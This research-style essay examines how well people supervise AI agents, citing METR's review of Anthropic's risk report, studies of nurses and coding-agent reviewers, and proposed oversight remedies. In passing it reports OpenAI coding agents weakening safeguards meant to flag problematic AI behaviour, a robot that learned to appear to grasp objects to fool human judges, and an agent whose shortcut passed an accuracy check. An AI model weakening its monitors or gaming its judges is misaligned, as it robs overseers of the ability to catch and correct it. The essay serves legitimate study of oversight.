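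Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR might have judged the safeguards differently with fuller access.

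If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that people are supervising these systems well, because a weak agent would have produced the same record under weak supervision. As capabilities grow, safeguards and training will have to prevent the catastrophes that the models' own limits now prevent. Anthropic needs to find out, before those limits disappear, whether safeguards and training can do this.

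This may not be far off. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had much greater access to non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold concerns research ability, not the ability to evade supervision, but an agent that can do more of the research also has more opportunities to affect the systems that monitor it. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

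### Disagreement within human factors

Before agents came into wide use, human factors researchers already disagreed about how much of their field would still apply after this change. In 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, ten of them independently answered the same questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems across as many domains as people can. They broadly agreed that AGI could be dangerous and that their field should help control it, but they disagreed about whether existing methods were adequate for doing so.

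Catherine Burns, who designs displays and decision aids for healthcare, expected AGI to become an increasingly valuable team member. She thought that research on teamwork, the division of tasks and levels of automation would extend to it. Gemma Read, who studies transport safety, expected many traditional concepts to become redundant. She thought people would probably be unable to monitor and control a superintelligent system directly through interfaces designed by human developers, and that the system might design the interfaces itself. In her view, researchers should pay more attention to the larger system, including how regulation and social institutions could develop alongside the technology.

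Nancy Cooke, who studies teams, did not believe AGI was possible, because people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and she thought pursuing it was a waste of effort. She preferred narrow systems that each do one thing very well, much as a dog can learn to sniff out drugs or bombs but not both.

Cooke's proposal would restore the boundary that let people learn a machine's limits, and it is still sensible for anyone who can choose a narrow tool. But developers have built general systems instead. The supervisor's difficulty arises as soon as people give one machine many kinds of work and it outperforms them at some of it, whether or not today's agents count as generally intelligent.

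Burns and Read were partly answering different questions. Burns's expectation fits the agents in OpenAI's figures, which fail often enough for a competent reviewer to find plenty to correct. Read was describing a system far more capable than its supervisors, for which improving the supervisor's display would achieve little. Scott McLean, another of the ten, raised a problem that arises well before systems become that capable. Most of the field's methods are slow and describe a system at one moment, so an analysis of an agent may be out of date by the time the analyst finishes it. Three years later, Pak and colleagues still treat the basic effects of automation on people as unsettled for generative AI, so Burns's confidence still lacks experimental support.

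## What the approach corrects in "human in the loop" oversight

Governments and developers continue to rely on human supervision despite these doubts about it. The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop has four premises:

1. A person with authority over the machine is present.
2. That person can see what matters in the machine's work.
3. They can judge whether the work is right.
4. They can intervene in time.

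The conclusion that the person *will* catch serious errors is stronger than the premises, which describe only what a person *can* do.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act relies on much of this argument. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes being able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

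Some alignment methods depend on human judgment in a similar way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behavior. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the system's reward. Developers now commonly train language models on human feedback. The people who give this feedback need to see what matters and judge it correctly, even though they don't need a stop button.

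### Authority without the means to use it

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control," because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Passi and Singh (2026) use this statement to illustrate the promise of human oversight in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's abilities and limits, can observe what it is doing, and can control how it works. The builders of the agents they studied paid more attention to intervention than to knowledge or observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

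A person with authority but without this support may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," someone who takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions helped cause.

A common defense of human review is that it provides accountability as well as catching errors. Someone refused a loan may want a person to hear their side and reconsider, and an organization needs to know who answers for the decision. These are good reasons for human review even if the reviewer catches few errors, but only if the reviewer has the time, information and power to change the outcome. Passi and Singh therefore want organizations to specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or contest its output, and to treat this as part of that person's job instead of adding it to a full workload.

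### Seeing a problem in time to act

An airliner is a favorable setting for a human in the loop because the pilots have extensive training, dedicated instruments and clear authority. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to see how the automation had helped or hindered the crews. Woods (2025) lists their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

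Several findings concern what crews could see. Cues could be ambiguous or unreliable, and too many alerts could hide the ones a crew needed to diagnose a problem. One automated system could also mask another's fault, and if it compensated for the fault, it could put the aircraft in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from.

Crews also had trouble intervening. Automated systems could counteract or overrule them, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Misbehavior could speed up events, or occur in a phase of flight when the crew had little time to diagnose it. Crews had difficulty changing the automation's configuration, which made transfers of control "bumpy, large, and late." A crew can therefore have a working override but run out of time to use it while finding out what is wrong.

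Rayo and colleagues studied flights on which something had already gone wrong, so their findings don't show how often automation causes such trouble. They also found that crews play a central role in resolving the problems automation causes. The re-analysis is therefore a reason to support crews better rather than remove them.

One of its themes is that people have more to observe when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. This applies directly to AI agents, because when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, someone still has to check whether the monitor works.

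There is less evidence about how people oversee agents in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, held in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, perhaps because they usually assigned small tasks that finished quickly. When they noticed a mistake during a run, they could not reliably correct it. One developer could not get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

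They did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They listed things it must never delete, wrote plans with it, and divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately. The usual argument leaves out this work because it starts with a person watching a machine that is already running.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent finished, when a full record may be available but too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

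Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent all of them, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's accuracy check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

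### Judging the machine's answer

People who see the relevant information may still misjudge it if the machine's answer changes how they interpret it. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested this in 2025 with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Participants performed well if they showed more concern for the emergency patients and less for the others.

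*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases unaided, so a loss of about 100% means roughly that they could no longer tell the two apart. A larger loss means that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own, but a misleading prediction led them to get even these wrong.

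Adding explanatory annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away." A less prominent prediction or a different kind of explanation might have worked better.

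Nearly all the participants were students, and they were rating historical cases, not treating patients. The results are still strong evidence against assuming that a person who can judge a case alone can also judge it after seeing the machine's answer.

The study demonstrates joint activity testing, a method the researchers have been developing since 2020. Testers choose cases on which the machine performs well, moderately and badly. They measure how people do with and without the machine, and report results separately for each level of machine performance. According to Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), testing must at minimum evaluate people and AI together and cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

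A simple calculation shows why the results should be separate. Suppose a tool gives its most accurate predictions in nine cases out of ten and its most misleading prediction in the tenth. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the average change is

*0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ 43%*

A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the tool greatly improved its nurses' judgment, and would miss that in one case out of ten they would do much better without it.

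Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 calls for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. The article does mention automation bias, but their study suggests that a warning about bias would be weak protection. Participants failed because they did not reliably recognize when the AI was wrong, not because they made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to it. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system effectively, however, and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider to demonstrate this with a joint activity test. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a provider who offers only a warning and an override button than to the article itself.

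### Reviewing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar test with a coding agent. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and told them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality. The agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks, visibly failed the checks on two, and passed the checks on two with code that contained a silent defect.

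Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the misses, they accepted the defective code and rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The table shows how far they got with these tasks.

| What participants did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
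| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without taking all these steps. The largest drop is between doing some extra checking and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

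People don't always fix the defects they are able to fix. Participants had authority over the code, could read all of it and could run any test they liked, but even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57% of their silent defects.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people reviewing a more reliable agent will see fewer of the failures that prompt them to look closely.

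The overall success rate is also specific to these tasks. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task, and one said the stakes felt too low to deserve more effort.

The interviews suggest that the same habits exist in professional work. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts developers use when reviewing an agent's code: assuming the agent followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skimming for problems, and trusting the agent on subjects they don't know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit."

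Other developers were stricter, and one read and approved every line of serious work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews also can't show how many errors a shortcut lets through, though the laboratory study shows how relying on passing tests can fail. But Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard the shortcuts as laziness, since nobody can inspect everything a fast agent produces and still save time by using it.

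### Whether oversight erodes the skills it needs

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely do the work lose their skill at it and their sense of what the system is doing. They then have to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than routine work does.

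Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents reproduce this problem, and summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper reviews other people's research, which links sustained use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. This research includes early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Crowston, who studies software developers, told Scientific American that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves.

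This evidence supports the claim that using AI can weaken skills needed for oversight. It is less direct evidence that overseeing an agent weakens them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agentic tools were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, although a sample of 36 could easily be too small to detect a moderate effect.

Participants also improved with practice. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds but recognized more of the defects in the second. Some of the improvement may be specific to the experiment, since one participant began to suspect a trap. Still, it suggests that overseeing an agent can build skill if people find out what they missed, which they seldom do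 after approving an agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that careless approval could make future agents harder to oversee. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, so the next model learns to produce confident, simplified plans that people approve without much thought. The supervisor then has even less reason to look closely.

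This feedback loop is a conjecture, and they call it "potential". They cite evidence for parts of it, including a finding that users prefer and trust models that validate them more often than other people would, but they report no case of the whole loop occurring in an agent. The loop also depends on developers treating approval as evidence of good work, and developers could avoid that by auditing approvals before training on them.

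Alignment researchers have long known that training on human judgment can go wrong in this way. OpenAI's account of the 2017 work describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. Later research has tried to give human judges AI assistance, or to replace some of their feedback with feedback from AI models.

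Adding judges helps only if their errors differ, as they did in the pooled medical diagnoses. CSE adds that people's errors can follow the machine's, as they did in the nursing study. Extra judges who saw the same misleading prediction might therefore make the same mistake. An AI assistant that helps people judge another model's work could mislead them in the same way, so developers should test the assistant and its users together.

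### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

Better interfaces would help. Passi and Singh want users to be able to click on part of an agent's output and see the steps and reasoning behind it. This would make a long record much easier to use, though they consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor substitute for a reliable audit.

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect would work even if the agent's account were false. These include enforced limits on the agent's actions and audits that check its summary against raw logs it cannot alter. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation. Organizations can plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, then show the reviewers what they missed.

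Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think before seeing an answer. Measuring reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data for other purposes. Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who catches all of them might still miss a failure that an agent had concealed in a new way.

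Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's prediction is the remedy that best fits the nursing results, since participants could often judge a case correctly until they saw a misleading prediction. This is practical for a patient's chart, which a nurse can assess in minutes, but a reviewer would have to redo much of a day's programming to form an independent view of it. Dividing the work into smaller pieces, as the developers did, makes independent checks more practical but gives up some of the autonomy that makes an agent useful.
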